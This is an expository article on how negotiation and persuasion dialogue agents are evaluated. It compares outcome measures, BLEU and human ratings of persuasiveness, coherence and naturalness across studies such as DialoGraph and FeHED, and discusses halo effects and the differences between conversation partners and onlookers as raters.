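# Evaluating negotiation and persuasion dialogue agents: human ratings, outcomes and the limits of BLEU

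## Negotiation and persuasion agents, and the ways to judge them

A negotiation or persuasion dialogue agent is a computer program that talks with someone to obtain a particular result, such as a good price, a share of some goods, a donation or a change of mind. Such programs are older than today's chatbots. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) lists forerunners in law from 1993 and in car sales from 2000. Researchers call these conversations strategic dialogue or, very often, non-collaborative dialogue. The parties' interests differ at least in part, but they still have to talk to each other to achieve anything.

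That difference of interests makes the agents hard to judge. With most service chatbots, evaluators can define success before the conversation starts. The usual example is booking a table. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,438 typed conversations between crowd workers playing tourists and clerks, and every tourist had a written goal. One tourist had to find a moderately priced restaurant in the same area as the hotel, book a table for 18:30 and get the booking's reference number. A system playing the clerk is scored on how often it names a suitable place (the Inform rate) and how often it also supplies every detail the tourist asked for (the Success rate). A program can check both against the goal.

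Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, took this further for customer service. They rewrote each simulated customer's instructions until only one final state of the shop's database was possible, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to catch ambiguities. They then grade mostly by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the correct one. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls this final-state evaluation and notes that it ignores the quality of the interaction. It remains in common use. *Counsel* (2026), for instance, draws on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks.

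No one can write an answer key for a negotiation, because a price that pleases the seller costs the buyer money, and both would usually accept a range of prices. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls negotiation "semi-verifiable". A program can check whether the parties agreed and on what terms, but it has no comparable way to check the reasoning and language that led to that outcome.

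### Three standard tasks

Most of the research on evaluation rests on three datasets of conversations between people, all collected from paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform.

CraigslistBargain comes from He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. They took 1,402 real advertisements from the classifieds site Craigslist, for cars, bikes, phones, furniture and the like, and had one worker play the seller and another the buyer. Both see the listed price. The buyer also gets a private target, set at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times that price. This target is something to aim for and not a limit, so a buyer may end up paying more. They chat freely until one enters an offer and the other accepts it, or until someone quits. The 6,682 dialogues contain a good deal of real haggling. In one, a buyer with a target of 192 dollars opens at 150 for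 a ten-year-old television listed at 275, and the two settle on 225 with free delivery. (The delivery is worth something too, and the price alone does not show it.)

In DealOrNoDeal, described by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues in *Deal or No Deal?*, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has different hidden values for the items, and the whole set is always worth 10 points to each player. One example has three books, two hats and a ball. The first player values a book at 1, a hat at 3 and the ball at 1, while the second values a book at 2, a hat at 1 and the ball at 2. They agree that the first takes both hats and two books, for 8 points, and the second takes a book and the ball, for 4. Their combined 12 points exceed the 10 either could get by taking everything, because the hats went to the player who valued them more. If the players fail to agree, or record different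 versions of the deal, both get nothing. The dataset has 5,808 dialogues.

In Persuasion for Good, a dataset by Wang and colleagues, one worker, the persuader, tries to convince another, the persuadee, to donate part of their task payment to the charity Save the Children. The persuader gets tips on tactics, while the persuadee knows only that the conversation will be about a charity. After at least ten turns, each of them privately enters a donation, from nothing up to the full payment. Across 1,017 dialogues, 54% of persuadees donated something. Wang and colleagues distinguish the task from negotiation because the persuader aims to change one particular person's attitude and decision rather than reach an agreement between both sides.

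The tasks also differ in how much room they leave for mutual gain. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classes DealOrNoDeal as integrative, or win-win, since a trade can leave both players better off, and the other two as distributive, or win-lose. This matters for evaluation because a high score for one side means a worse result for the other in a negotiation over price alone, but not necessarily in a division of goods.

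All three have the weakness that the workers were playing parts. The sellers in CraigslistBargain didn't own the items they were selling. The donations in Persuasion for Good came out of real earnings, but they averaged 35 cents. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) criticizes the existing bargaining datasets for lacking the variety and complexity of real bargaining.

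### A tyre kit for 40 dollars

One example from CraigslistBargain shows most of the difficulty of judging these agents. In *Augmenting Non-Collaborative Dialog Systems with Explicit Semantic and Strategic Dialog History*, Zhou, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2019) built several systems to play the seller. The item is a new kit for converting bicycle tyres, listed at 40 dollars, and the buyer's private target is 36. A human buyer says hello, asks how old the kit is, remarks that the price is a bit high and asks to pay 30.

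A system called HED agrees and enters an offer of 30, which the buyer accepts. A system called FeHED replies that it can't go that low but could go down to 38.4. The buyer proposes 35, and the published example ends there without a deal.

Both replies are grammatical, fit what the buyer has just asked and would look normal coming from a person. But HED negotiated very badly, selling the kit for 6 dollars less than the buyer was hoping to pay. *DIALOGRAPH* (Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) opens with the same kind of pair, two equally fluent replies that lead to different deals. Zhou and colleagues' example shows why fluency isn't enough to judge how well an agent negotiates, but they chose it to show FeHED at its best, so it is little evidence of how often either system behaves this way.

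Such replies can differ in dialogue act or in strategy. A dialogue act is the basic function of an utterance, such as greeting, asking a question, proposing a price, agreeing or disagreeing. HED's reply is an agreement, and FeHED's is a refusal with a counter-offer. A strategy is the tactic an utterance uses, such as offering delivery, being polite, or mentioning one's children to build rapport. In another version of the tyre-kit conversation, the buyer offers 30 dollars and promises to pick the kit up. One system asks for 37.6 dollars, and FeHED asks for the same price but offers to deliver. These two replies have the same dialogue act and differ only in strategy.

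An utterance can carry several strategies at once. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a buyer says good morning, explains that a brother wrecked the old kit and asks for a new pair at 10 dollars. They label the dialogue act as an introduction, and the strategies as proposing a price, being informal and talking about family. The two terms overlap somewhat, since some lists treat proposing a price as an act and others treat it as a strategy. For persuasion, Wang and colleagues distinguish ten strategies. Seven are appeals (to logic, to emotion, to the charity's credentials and so on) and three are types of question, such as asking whether the persuadee has heard of the charity.

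### Ratings, outcomes and references

Researchers have three kinds of evidence about whether a reply or a whole conversation was any good.

Researchers can ask people to rate the agent, usually from 1 to 5, on qualities such as persuasiveness, coherence and naturalness. The rater may be the person who talked to the agent or someone who only reads the transcript. Zhou and colleagues used both kinds of rater.

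Evaluators can judge an agent by the outcome of its dialogue, such as the price agreed for a tyre kit, the points earned from hats and books, or the size of a donation. To compare the price of a tyre kit with that of a car, they put both on a common scale that runs from the buyer's target to the listed price.

Evaluators can also compare the reply with a reference, which is what a human seller wrote at that point in a recorded conversation. The usual score is BLEU, which rises with the number of short word sequences the two texts share. This is cheap and needs neither a rater nor a buyer. But if the recorded seller conceded easily and wrote "I can do that", HED's reply would match the reference and FeHED's would not. This is plausible, because He and colleagues found that such phrases are frequent in negotiation dialogues, and that a model trained to imitate the wording closes deals too quickly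 as a result. Lewis and colleagues had already seen this in DealOrNoDeal, where models trained on imitation wrote fluent English but were "overly willing to compromise".

The literature does not always separate these kinds of evidence. Zhan and colleagues sort the measures into goal-based, game-based and human ones. Their goal-based group includes both BLEU and the rate at which an agent completes its task, and their human group includes the share of dialogues that end in agreement, which is an outcome rather than an opinion. Sorting measures by where the evidence comes from seems more useful, because opinions, prices and counts of shared words are prone to different errors.

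Each of these measures can be judged on its reliability and validity, two concepts from educational and psychological testing that *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies to machine-written text. A measure is reliable if it gives about the same result when repeated, for example with other raters or another sample of conversations. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A measure can be reliable without being valid. BLEU, for example, always gives the same score for the same pair of texts, but that doesn't show that a high score means good bargaining.

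*Persuasion for Good* illustrates both reliability and validity. Four research assistants labelled the persuaders' sentences by strategy, and after some practice their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was above 0.70 for every category. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so the labels were fairly reliable. Their validity, meaning whether they capture what moves people to give, is more doubtful. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used language models to label all 1,017 dialogues and found that the strategy categories have only limited power to predict donations.

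Even a donation is imperfect evidence of persuasion. In this experiment, 54% of persuadees donated, but so did 42% of the persuaders, whose job was to persuade. Some persuaders gave to set an example, but many participants were apparently willing to give a few cents without being persuaded, so we cannot assume that the conversation won over every persuadee who donated.

### The systems behind the scores

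Four systems from 2019 to 2021 recur in the evidence on these measures, mostly because their builders tested each one with ratings, prices and BLEU.

HED (hierarchical encoder-decoder) is a plain model that gets no information about dialogue acts or strategies. One neural network turns each utterance into a list of numbers, another combines these into a summary of the conversation so far, and a third writes the reply word by word. HED+RNN adds a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, to track the tactics used so far.

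FeHED replaces that tracker with two finite-state transducers, one for dialogue acts and one for strategies. Each is a small map of states learned from the training conversations, and each state has a probability for every possible next move. After the buyer bid 30 for the tyre kit, the dialogue-act transducer assigned a probability of 0.51 to proposing a price and only 0.11 to agreeing, which probably explains why FeHED didn't accept the bid. DialoGraph, by Joshi and colleagues, instead uses a graph in which each strategy in each utterance is a node linked to the strategies that come after it. The system learns a weight for each link.

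Models with the same name can differ between papers. Joshi and colleagues compared DialoGraph with their own versions of HED, HED+RNN and FeHED, which used the pretrained language model BERT to process the utterances. Their HED is therefore not the HED that sold the tyre kit for 30 dollars, and scores from the two papers can't be compared directly.

Large language models have since replaced all four as negotiators, but the tasks are still in use. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, ran two current models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on both Persuasion for Good and CraigslistBargain, with other language models playing the persuadee and the seller. Depending on the model and the set-up, between 85% and 97% of the simulated persuadees gave something, compared with 54% of real people in 2019. The new persuaders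 may be better, or the simulated persuadees may be easier to persuade, and we can't tell which from these figures alone.

On CraigslistBargain, the models, playing the buyer, reached a deal more than 90% of the time in every set-up. The quality of those deals varied much more, with averages from 0.16 to 0.73 on a scale where 0 is halfway between the two sides' target prices and 1 is the buyer's target. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern among 13 language-model agents. The frontier models nearly always close a deal when one is possible, but they differ in how much of the available gain they take. In 2018, He and colleagues' nine systems closed between 22% and 85% of their Craigslist negotiations with people, so the agreement rate alone could still distinguish between systems.

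## What persuasiveness, coherence and naturalness mean on a rating form

An agent's score of 3.5 for persuasiveness is usually the average of how strongly people agreed with a short statement, such as "My task partner was persuasive". The meaning of the score depends on that statement and on how people interpret it. DialoGraph, the graph-based seller from 2021, is a useful first example because Joshi and colleagues published their rating form and one of their results is very odd.

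### The DialoGraph questionnaire

Joshi and colleagues recruited Mechanical Turk workers to play the buyer and bargain with a bot playing the seller. They tested HED, HED+RNN, FeHED, DialoGraph and HED+Transformer, which uses a transformer to track acts and strategies. Each worker met only one bot, because earlier research suggested that people get better at chatting with practice. After the researchers removed incomplete conversations and those in which the worker wasn't trying to negotiate, 90 dialogues remained, "about 20 per model".

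After the chat, the worker rated five statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One was about whether the worker had understood the task. Two others were "My task partner was persuasive" and "My task partner was human-like (natural)". For coherence, workers judged whether the bot's responses were "on topic and in accordance with the conversation history". The last statement was "My task partner perfectly understood what I was typing". Joshi and colleagues call this quality "understandable", which is misleading because a bot can write clear sentences without understanding anything the buyer types.

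These are the average answers, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| System | Persuasive | Coherent | Natural | Understandable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HED | 2.50 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| HED+RNN | 2.81 | 3.27 | 3.36 | 3.27 |
| HED+Transformer | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.70 | 3.40 |
| FeHED | 3.30 | 3.75 | 3.70 | 3.69 |
| DialoGraph | 3.58 | 3.94 | 3.75 | 3.70 |

HED came last on three of the qualities but beat every other system on naturalness by at least 0.75 points. It also sold, on average, for less than the buyer's target. DialoGraph came first on every quality except naturalness, but it led HED+Transformer by only 0.08 points on persuasiveness and FeHED by only 0.01 on understanding.

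### Why HED seemed so human

Joshi and colleagues read the conversations and found that HED's replies were short and not very coherent. Their example is "Yes it is", which is natural but generic and irrelevant to the context. They believe replies like this are why HED scored so high on naturalness.

This makes some sense, because real sellers do write like that, and a bot that sticks to stock phrases has fewer chances to write something no person would. DialoGraph relied less on stock phrases, and in one published example it greets the buyer of a tyre kit by remarking that they are interested in "my apartment". But short replies can't be the whole explanation, because HED+RNN wrote even shorter ones (3.61 words per turn, against 4.25 for HED) and got the lowest naturalness score.

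The 4.50 may also come from very few people, because all four of HED's averages end in .50. An average of two whole-number answers can only end in .00 or .50. With 20 answers, there are 20 possible endings (.00, .05, .10 and so on), so four averages ending in .50 would be unlikely. No other system has more than two averages ending in .50. HED's average number of turns is exactly 11.00, which also suggests a small sample.

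Probably only two people, or perhaps four, rated HED after the pruning. If it was two, the other systems would have had 22 dialogues each on average, which roughly fits "about 20 per model". This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a count that Joshi and colleagues report. But if it is right, HED's 4.50 could be the average of two ratings, one from a worker who agreed that HED was human-like and one from a worker who strongly agreed. That is very weak evidence that HED seemed more human than DialoGraph. A reply can still be natural without being coherent or persuasive.

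### Two invented replies

Suppose the buyer offers 25 dollars for a tyre kit listed at 40, and the seller replies, "Sure, 25 works for me, and I can drop it off tonight." The reply is on topic, fits what came before, could have been written by a person and shows that the seller understood the offer. An honest buyer would strongly agree with three of the four statements on the form. But the seller has also given up 15 dollars and offered free delivery without getting anything in return. Only the persuasiveness rating could reflect this, and it might not. The buyer persuaded the seller, so the buyer should disagree that the seller was persuasive, but a buyer who is pleased with the price may well rate the seller generously.

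The buyer might ask whether the kit fits a 26-inch wheel, and the seller might reply, "Yeah, it's been a great kit, I hate to let it go." The reply ignores the question, but it is natural, since plenty of people write like this, especially when they don't know the answer. It is also on topic, since it is about the kit, but it doesn't fit the conversation history very well. Joshi and colleagues put both of these conditions for coherence into one statement, so one buyer might agree because the reply is on topic and another might disagree because it doesn't fit the history.

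Coherence also differs from strategic consistency, which is whether an agent's offers and concessions fit together as a plan. In another of the published examples, DialoGraph asks for 37.20 dollars, the buyer apologizes and says they only have 36, and DialoGraph replies "I can do that". The buyer thanks it, and DialoGraph then enters a formal offer of 37.20. Every message up to the offer fits the one before it, and the offer is still about the kit, but it breaks the agreement on 36 dollars. Conversely, a bot that answered every message with "40 dollars" would have a consistent bargaining position, but its conversation would be incoherent.

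### Persuasive, likeable and forceful

Someone who agrees that a bot "was persuasive" could mean that it argued well, that it would convince other people, or that it convinced them personally. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, collected separate ratings for some of these meanings. They had 480 workers from a Japanese crowdsourcing site chat about healthy eating with an agent built on GPT-4.1. Afterwards, each participant rated the persuasiveness of each of the agent's messages from 1 to 5, and rated whether they "had accepted the persuasion" at each of their own replies.

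One published conversation shows how widely ratings of persuasiveness and acceptance can differ. The agent suggests keeping bananas and yogurt at home, using a delivery service, buying frozen vegetables and cooking extra at weekends. The participant objects to every suggestion, saying that being tired takes away the appetite, waiting for deliveries is stressful and frozen food tastes bad. This person gave four of the agent's five messages a 4 for persuasiveness and the other a 2, but rated their own acceptance as 1 throughout. These ratings are compatible because a person can recognize a reasonable argument and still not want to act on it.

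*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasiveness differently, as a text's "actual ability to persuade and change intentions, attitudes, or behaviors". Its raters had to guess at this effect because they were reading messages addressed to someone else. The 25 raters, graduate students and researchers in AI, compared messages two at a time without knowing which method had produced them.

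Two of the four methods used Bayesian persuasion, in which the persuader openly describes how often they would exaggerate, so that the listener can work out how far to believe them. One version spelled out the probability calculations, and the other gave the same reasoning in everyday language. Each version appeared in 75 comparisons on each quality. They did about equally well on persuasiveness, with 45 wins for the version with calculations and 41 for the everyday version. On emotional resonance (whether the text moves the reader), the version with calculations won 21 times and the everyday version 46 times.

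Raters can find a message persuasive without liking it or checking that it is right. Some raters said the calculations gave "a sense of authority" even when they hadn't fully verified them.

Forcefulness is harder to separate from persuasiveness, because pushing is one way to persuade. Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, gave a charity persuasion agent a list of 31 strategies, including time pressure and appeals to scarcity. Two annotators each read 300 pairs of dialogues and preferred this agent for persuasiveness 72.5% of the time, against 18.7% for an agent with only the ten strategies from Persuasion for Good. But when they rated the new agent's dialogues for realism, they often gave low scores to those in which it imposed its suggestions without much empathy. They gave these reasons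 only for their realism ratings, so it is unclear whether they found the pushy passages persuasive or preferred the agent in spite of them.

### Natural, fluent and human-like

The definition of naturalness varies even more. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), a study of natural language generation (NLG, the automatic writing of text), raters judged an utterance's naturalness by whether a native speaker could have produced it. They judged grammar and fluency separately, as "quality". This is sensible because the two often differ. A native speaker could have typed "u take 30 cash today?", although it is ungrammatical. A polished paragraph that thanks the buyer for their thoughtful offer and summarizes the benefits of a tyre kit is fluent, but few sellers would write it.

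Joshi and colleagues' term "human-like" is broader than this because it describes the dialogue partner rather than a single sentence. A native speaker might write any one of a bot's replies, but the bot can still seem mechanical because it keeps repeating itself. Nozue and colleagues' annotators complained about this kind of repetition.

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) makes coherence part of naturalness. Annotators read negotiations between several simulated parties and judged whether each one flowed smoothly and sounded human, and whether the responses were "coherent and contextually appropriate". The lowest score was for "robotic, incoherent, or disjointed" conversations, and the highest was for those "indistinguishable from human conversation". HED's irrelevant "Yes it is" could score high on Joshi and colleagues' statement, but it should lose points under these instructions.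 HED's 4.50 is therefore not comparable with the average of 4.35 that Liu and colleagues report, although both are naturalness scores out of 5.

### Halo effects

Even when the definitions are clear, raters may not judge each quality separately. A halo effect occurs when someone's general impression, good or bad, influences their judgement of particular qualities. A buyer annoyed by a bot might give it low ratings on every quality.

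Some of the DialoGraph ratings move together across the five systems. The average scores for coherence and for understanding the buyer have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together. Persuasiveness and coherence correlate at 0.91. Naturalness correlates negatively with coherence, but only because of HED. Among the other four systems, the correlation is 0.85. These correlations are based on only four or five averages, so they could easily have been different with other systems.

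Larger datasets show a similar pattern. *FineD-Eval* (2022) analyzes FED, a collection of chatbot dialogues in which five people rated each dialogue on 11 qualities. Correlations between the qualities ranged from 0.38 to 0.88. Coherence and understanding were so closely related that the analysis grouped them together, which fits the DialoGraph figures. In *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (2021), 100 participants rated five versions of a conversational system, and their ratings of coherence and likeability correlated at 0.69.

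None of this proves that there is a halo, because two ratings can correlate either when raters confuse the qualities or when the qualities really do occur together. One of those five versions chose its topics at random, and another was secretly a person, so we would expect people to find the random one both less coherent and less likeable. Similarly, a bot that doesn't understand the buyer will usually give irrelevant replies.

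There is also some evidence on the other side. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compares human ratings on several criteria across six text-generation tasks, and most pairs of criteria had low or moderate correlations, below 0.5. The highest, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was. (The measure here was Kendall's tau, which tends to give lower values than other correlation measures, so this may exaggerate the contrast with FED.)

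He, Liu and colleagues' raters also distinguished between the qualities. They preferred the two Bayesian methods over the other two in 61% of comparisons for persuasiveness and 69% for logical coherence, but in only 42% for emotional resonance and 41% for fluency. A strong halo effect would have pushed all four figures in the same direction, yet two of the definitions encourage one. Logical coherence includes whether the arguments are "persuasive", and emotional resonance is about reactions "that enhance persuasiveness", so a rater who found a message persuasive already had a reason to choose it for both.

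Collecting the ratings separately can reduce the problem. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) did this for the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition between systems that turn data into sentences. Crowd workers judged naturalness in one task, where they saw only the sentences, and quality in another, where they also saw the data that the sentences should express. A worker who hadn't seen the data couldn't mark a sentence down as unnatural because it got a fact wrong. Researchers could easily do the same with negotiation transcripts by showing a single reply to those who judge naturalness and the whole conversation to those who judge coherence. This doesn't work when the raters have just bargained with the bot themselves, because they have already seen the whole conversation.

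### One name, several qualities

The confusion over names extends across natural language generation. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers with human evaluations, published between 2000 and 2019 at the field's main conferences. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single qualities, under 204 different names. Howcroft and colleagues grouped the evaluations by what the researchers had apparently measured, and found 71 distinct qualities. Many of the names were therefore synonyms. Other names, such as readability, had different meanings in different papers.

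In 279 of the 478 evaluations, the paper didn't define the quality being rated, and in 311 it left out the question or instruction that the raters saw. As a result, Howcroft and colleagues had trouble agreeing on which quality an evaluation had measured. In a trial of their second set of guidelines, even the five annotators who agreed most with the rest reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.25, where 0 is chance. The figure of 71 is therefore rather uncertain. It still seems safe to conclude that readers often can't tell what a score means, since nine specialists with detailed guidelines couldn't either.

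Persuasion research has the same problem. He, Liu and colleagues define fluency as whether a text has "smooth connections between context and sentences with consistent themes", which is much closer to what Joshi and colleagues call coherence than to grammar. Logical coherence in He, Liu and colleagues' paper is about the quality of the arguments, so it is not equivalent to Joshi and colleagues' coherence, despite the similar name. A seller who writes "I can do 38 and deliver it" is coherent in Joshi and colleagues' sense without making any argument.

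This also makes it harder to test automatic measures against human ratings. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021), two automatic measures, GRADE and USR, matched human ratings of coherence well on one dataset and rather poorly on another. The measures may be unreliable, or the two groups of raters may have been judging different things. We can't tell which, because one dataset's creators didn't publish their exact instructions.

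### When every system sounds natural

In 2021 it was still informative to ask whether a bot seemed human, because some bots did not. Language models have changed this. In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, the average naturalness of the agents' messages was above 4 out of 5 in all four conditions. Liu and colleagues' average of 4.35 leaves a better system only 0.65 points to gain. Because of this ceiling effect, the scale can't distinguish good systems from very good ones when nearly all systems score close to the maximum.

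Scores that hardly vary can cause the same difficulty even when they aren't near the top of the scale. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) analysed which qualities make people like a chatbot. The results were clear for relevance and proactivity but inconclusive for consistency and emotional understanding, because the chatbot's ratings on those two barely changed from one conversation to the next.

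Sasaki and Inaba's participants still differed in their ratings of persuasiveness. In three of the conditions, a second agent, Yuu, took part as another person to be persuaded. Participants rated the persuader about 0.4 points higher when Yuu was persuaded than when Yuu stayed unconvinced. The same model with the same basic instructions played the persuader in both cases, so the rating partly reflected Yuu's reaction. This comparison isn't a fair test of the naturalness scale, though, because GPT-4.1 wrote all the messages and there was little reason to expect naturalness to differ between conditions.

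The survey *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024) lists fluency, coherence, contextualization, emotional expression, diversity and persuasiveness as the main qualities to rate. He, Liu and colleagues added credibility, which they define as whether a text seems trustworthy enough for its audience to believe it. Credibility is also useful to rate in negotiation, where a seller's claim that another buyer is coming at six only helps if the buyer believes it.

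Nozue and colleagues' realism rating is close to the older naturalness rating, since raters judged how much a dialogue resembled natural human conversation. But the average was only 3.73 out of 5, which leaves more room for improvement. The score was probably lower because annotators judged conduct over a whole conversation, including tactless pressure and repeated phrases, which language models still have trouble avoiding even when each sentence is fine. A language model also played the person being persuaded, which may have made the dialogues less realistic too.

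Many of these conversations now have a simulated partner, so some researchers rate the partner too. Liu and colleagues' annotators scored how clearly the simulated negotiators showed their assigned style, such as competing or avoiding conflict. A 5 on this scale means the style is "too strong", so the best score is 4. The average was 3.87.

*A Thousand Faces* (2026) uses a questionnaire that covers only the simulated persuadee. Three computer science students each read 400 dialogues from two datasets, without knowing which was which, and rated six statements from 1 to 7. The statements cover whether the persuadee has specific personal reasons for their position, whether those reasons affect how they respond, and how they come across in context. The study's own dataset had the higher average on all six. Its persuadees may be better in every respect, but a halo effect could also produce this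 result.

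## Ratings by the conversation partner and ratings by an onlooker

The buyers who rated DialoGraph had just bargained with it, whereas Nozue and colleagues' annotators had only read transcripts of the agent they rated. A rating is second-person if the rater took part in the conversation, because the rater is the "you" the system addressed, and third-person if the rater only read the transcript.

Zhou and colleagues use these terms, but others use different ones. He, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, use "partner evaluation" and "third-party evaluation". Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, call a user's ratings "online" or "first-party" and a reader's ratings "offline" or "third-party". *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) uses "first-person" and "third-party". "First-person"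 and "second-person" refer to the same rater, who is "I" from the user's point of view and "you" from the system's.

In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi contrast interactive evaluation with static evaluation, which they define more narrowly than rating by an onlooker. Their static rater sees a recorded conversation between people in which the system wrote only the last reply, and so can't notice the system repeating itself or forgetting what it said earlier, as someone reading a whole conversation with a bot could. Of the 20 chatbot papers in their survey, all from 2018 or later, 16 used static evaluation and only two collected ratings from people who had talked to the system.

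Researchers still use both kinds of rating for strategic dialogue. In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, the people the agent had tried to persuade rated it. For the negotiation agent *ASTRA* (2025), six people familiar with multi-issue bargaining read single offers in context and scored from 1 to 4 how well each offer served the agent's goal. An opponent who doesn't know the agent's priorities could hardly judge this.

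### What each rater knows

Suppose a buyer with a private target of 36 dollars settles on 38 for a tyre kit. The buyer knows whether the seller's arguments influenced the decision or 38 had seemed fine all along. A reader of the dialogue has to guess, and may not know the target. But the buyer doesn't know the lowest price the seller would have taken or whether the kit is really new. Researchers can show a reader the private information of one or both sides.

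The buyer reads each message to answer it, and afterwards rates the seller from memory. An onlooker can reread the dialogue, but may skim it because they never have to reply. The buyer is also the seller's opponent and cares about the price, while a hired onlooker usually has nothing at stake except the fee.

Both conversation partners and onlookers can judge how good a dialogue is separately from how much they like it. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* distinguishes preference from quality, with the example of readers who dislike a certain kind of story but still think it is well done. Similarly, a buyer can dislike a seller's style but still think the seller negotiated well.

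### Fifty buyers and fifty readers

Zhou and colleagues collected both kinds of rating for five sellers: FeHED, HED, HED+RNN, FeHED without its dialogue-act transducer, and FeHED without its strategy transducer.

For the second-person ratings, 50 Mechanical Turk workers played the buyer, bargained with the systems one after another, then compared them and rated each from 1 to 5. For the third-person ratings, one expert bargained with the systems and produced five dialogues for each. Another 50 workers read these dialogues and rated the seller. The table gives the averages, with the sale price scaled so that higher is better for the seller.

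| System | Persuasive (buyers / readers) | Coherent (buyers / readers) | Natural (buyers / readers) | Sale price (buyers' dialogues / expert's dialogues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeHED | 2.6 / 3.2 | 2.8 / 3.9 | 3.0 / 3.5 | 0.84 / 0.68 |
| FeHED without act tracking | 2.5 / 3.0 | 2.2 / 3.4 | 2.4 / 3.5 | 0.70 / 0.64 |
| FeHED without strategy tracking | 2.0 / 2.9 | 2.4 / 3.4 | 2.4 / 3.3 | 0.64 / 0.59 |
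| HED+RNN | 2.3 / 2.8 | 2.5 / 3.8 | 2.6 / 3.6 | 0.49 / 0.44 |
| HED | 1.8 / 2.9 | 1.9 / 3.4 | 1.9 / 3.1 | 0.62 / 0.50 |

The readers rated every system higher than the buyers did on every quality. They also saw less difference between the systems. On persuasiveness, the buyers put FeHED 0.8 points ahead of HED, while the readers put it only 0.3 points ahead. The buyers rated HED the least persuasive seller, but the readers rated it just above HED+RNN.

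The buyers rated their own conversations while the readers rated the expert's, so the readers' higher ratings don't show that readers are more generous than partners. Every system sold for less to the expert, which suggests that the difference in dialogues mattered. Perhaps the expert bargained harder. Someone who knows how such bots work may also write messages that they can handle, which would make the conversations smoother to read. With only five dialogues per system, some of the difference in ratings could also be chance.

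The paper's description of the study is also inconsistent. Five dialogues for each of five systems makes 25, but Zhou and colleagues give the total as 20, which would be right for four systems. Their methods section and the caption of their results table list only four systems, leaving out HED+RNN. Perhaps they added HED+RNN later and didn't update all of the text. If so, we can't be sure that its raters worked under the same conditions as the others.

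The text and the table are also inconsistent about naturalness. According to the text, the readers found FeHED more natural than all the other systems, while the buyers found it more natural than all except HED+RNN. In the table, however, the buyers gave FeHED the highest score, 3.0, and the readers rated HED+RNN slightly above it, at 3.6 against 3.5. Zhou and colleagues attribute the exception to how they trained HED+RNN, but a gap of 0.1 is so small that it hardly needs explaining.

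People rated only the negotiation systems. Zhou and colleagues also built a version of FeHED that asks for donations to charity, but they evaluated that version only with automatic scores. We therefore can't tell from this study whether partners and readers differ about persuasion in the narrower sense.

### Looking for a mutual friend

Testing whether taking part changes the rating requires conversation partners and onlookers to judge the same conversations, as they did in a 2017 study by He, Balakrishnan and colleagues. The study used a purely cooperative task. Two players each get a private list of 5 to 12 friends, with details such as school, employer and hobby. Exactly one friend is on both lists, and the players chat until they have both selected that friend.

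Mechanical Turk workers played with another person or with one of three bots, without knowing which. Rule followed hand-written rules. The other two bots, StanoNet and DynoNet, were neural networks, and only DynoNet updated its representation of the friends during the conversation. Afterwards the workers rated their partner from 1 to 5 for fluency, correctness, cooperation and human-likeness. At least five other workers then read each conversation, together with the list of the player they were judging, and rated the same qualities.

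On cooperation, the partners gave the rule-based bot (Rule) 3.5, DynoNet 3.8 and the human players 4.2. The readers gave both bots 3.9 and the humans 4.0, so the gap between humans and Rule was 0.7 points in the partners' ratings but only 0.1 in the readers'. The partners found the mutual friend about equally often with Rule (88% of games) and DynoNet (87%), so winning more often doesn't explain why they rated DynoNet higher.

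The raters' comments suggest why their ratings differed. The partners' main complaint about Rule was that it didn't listen or understand. Readers who explained their cooperation scores often mentioned that a player asked many questions and answered promptly, but these readers paid less attention to what the questions were about. Rule would do well by that standard. When it played against itself, it mentioned about ten names, schools and other details per game, compared with about six when people played each other.

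Partners and readers also disagreed about human-likeness. One partner gave Rule a 2 and commented "Didn't listen to me". The five readers of that conversation gave it an average of 4, and one wrote "definitely human". Readers often relied on surface features such as spelling mistakes, abbreviations or an opening "hiya". Partners' ratings depended more on whether the other player remembered what they had said and whether the two of them won the game.

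The partners' ratings weren't always sensible. One person gave StanoNet the full 5 for human-likeness but complained in the same form that it "took forever" and didn't answer questions correctly. Readers gave the same conversation 3.5.

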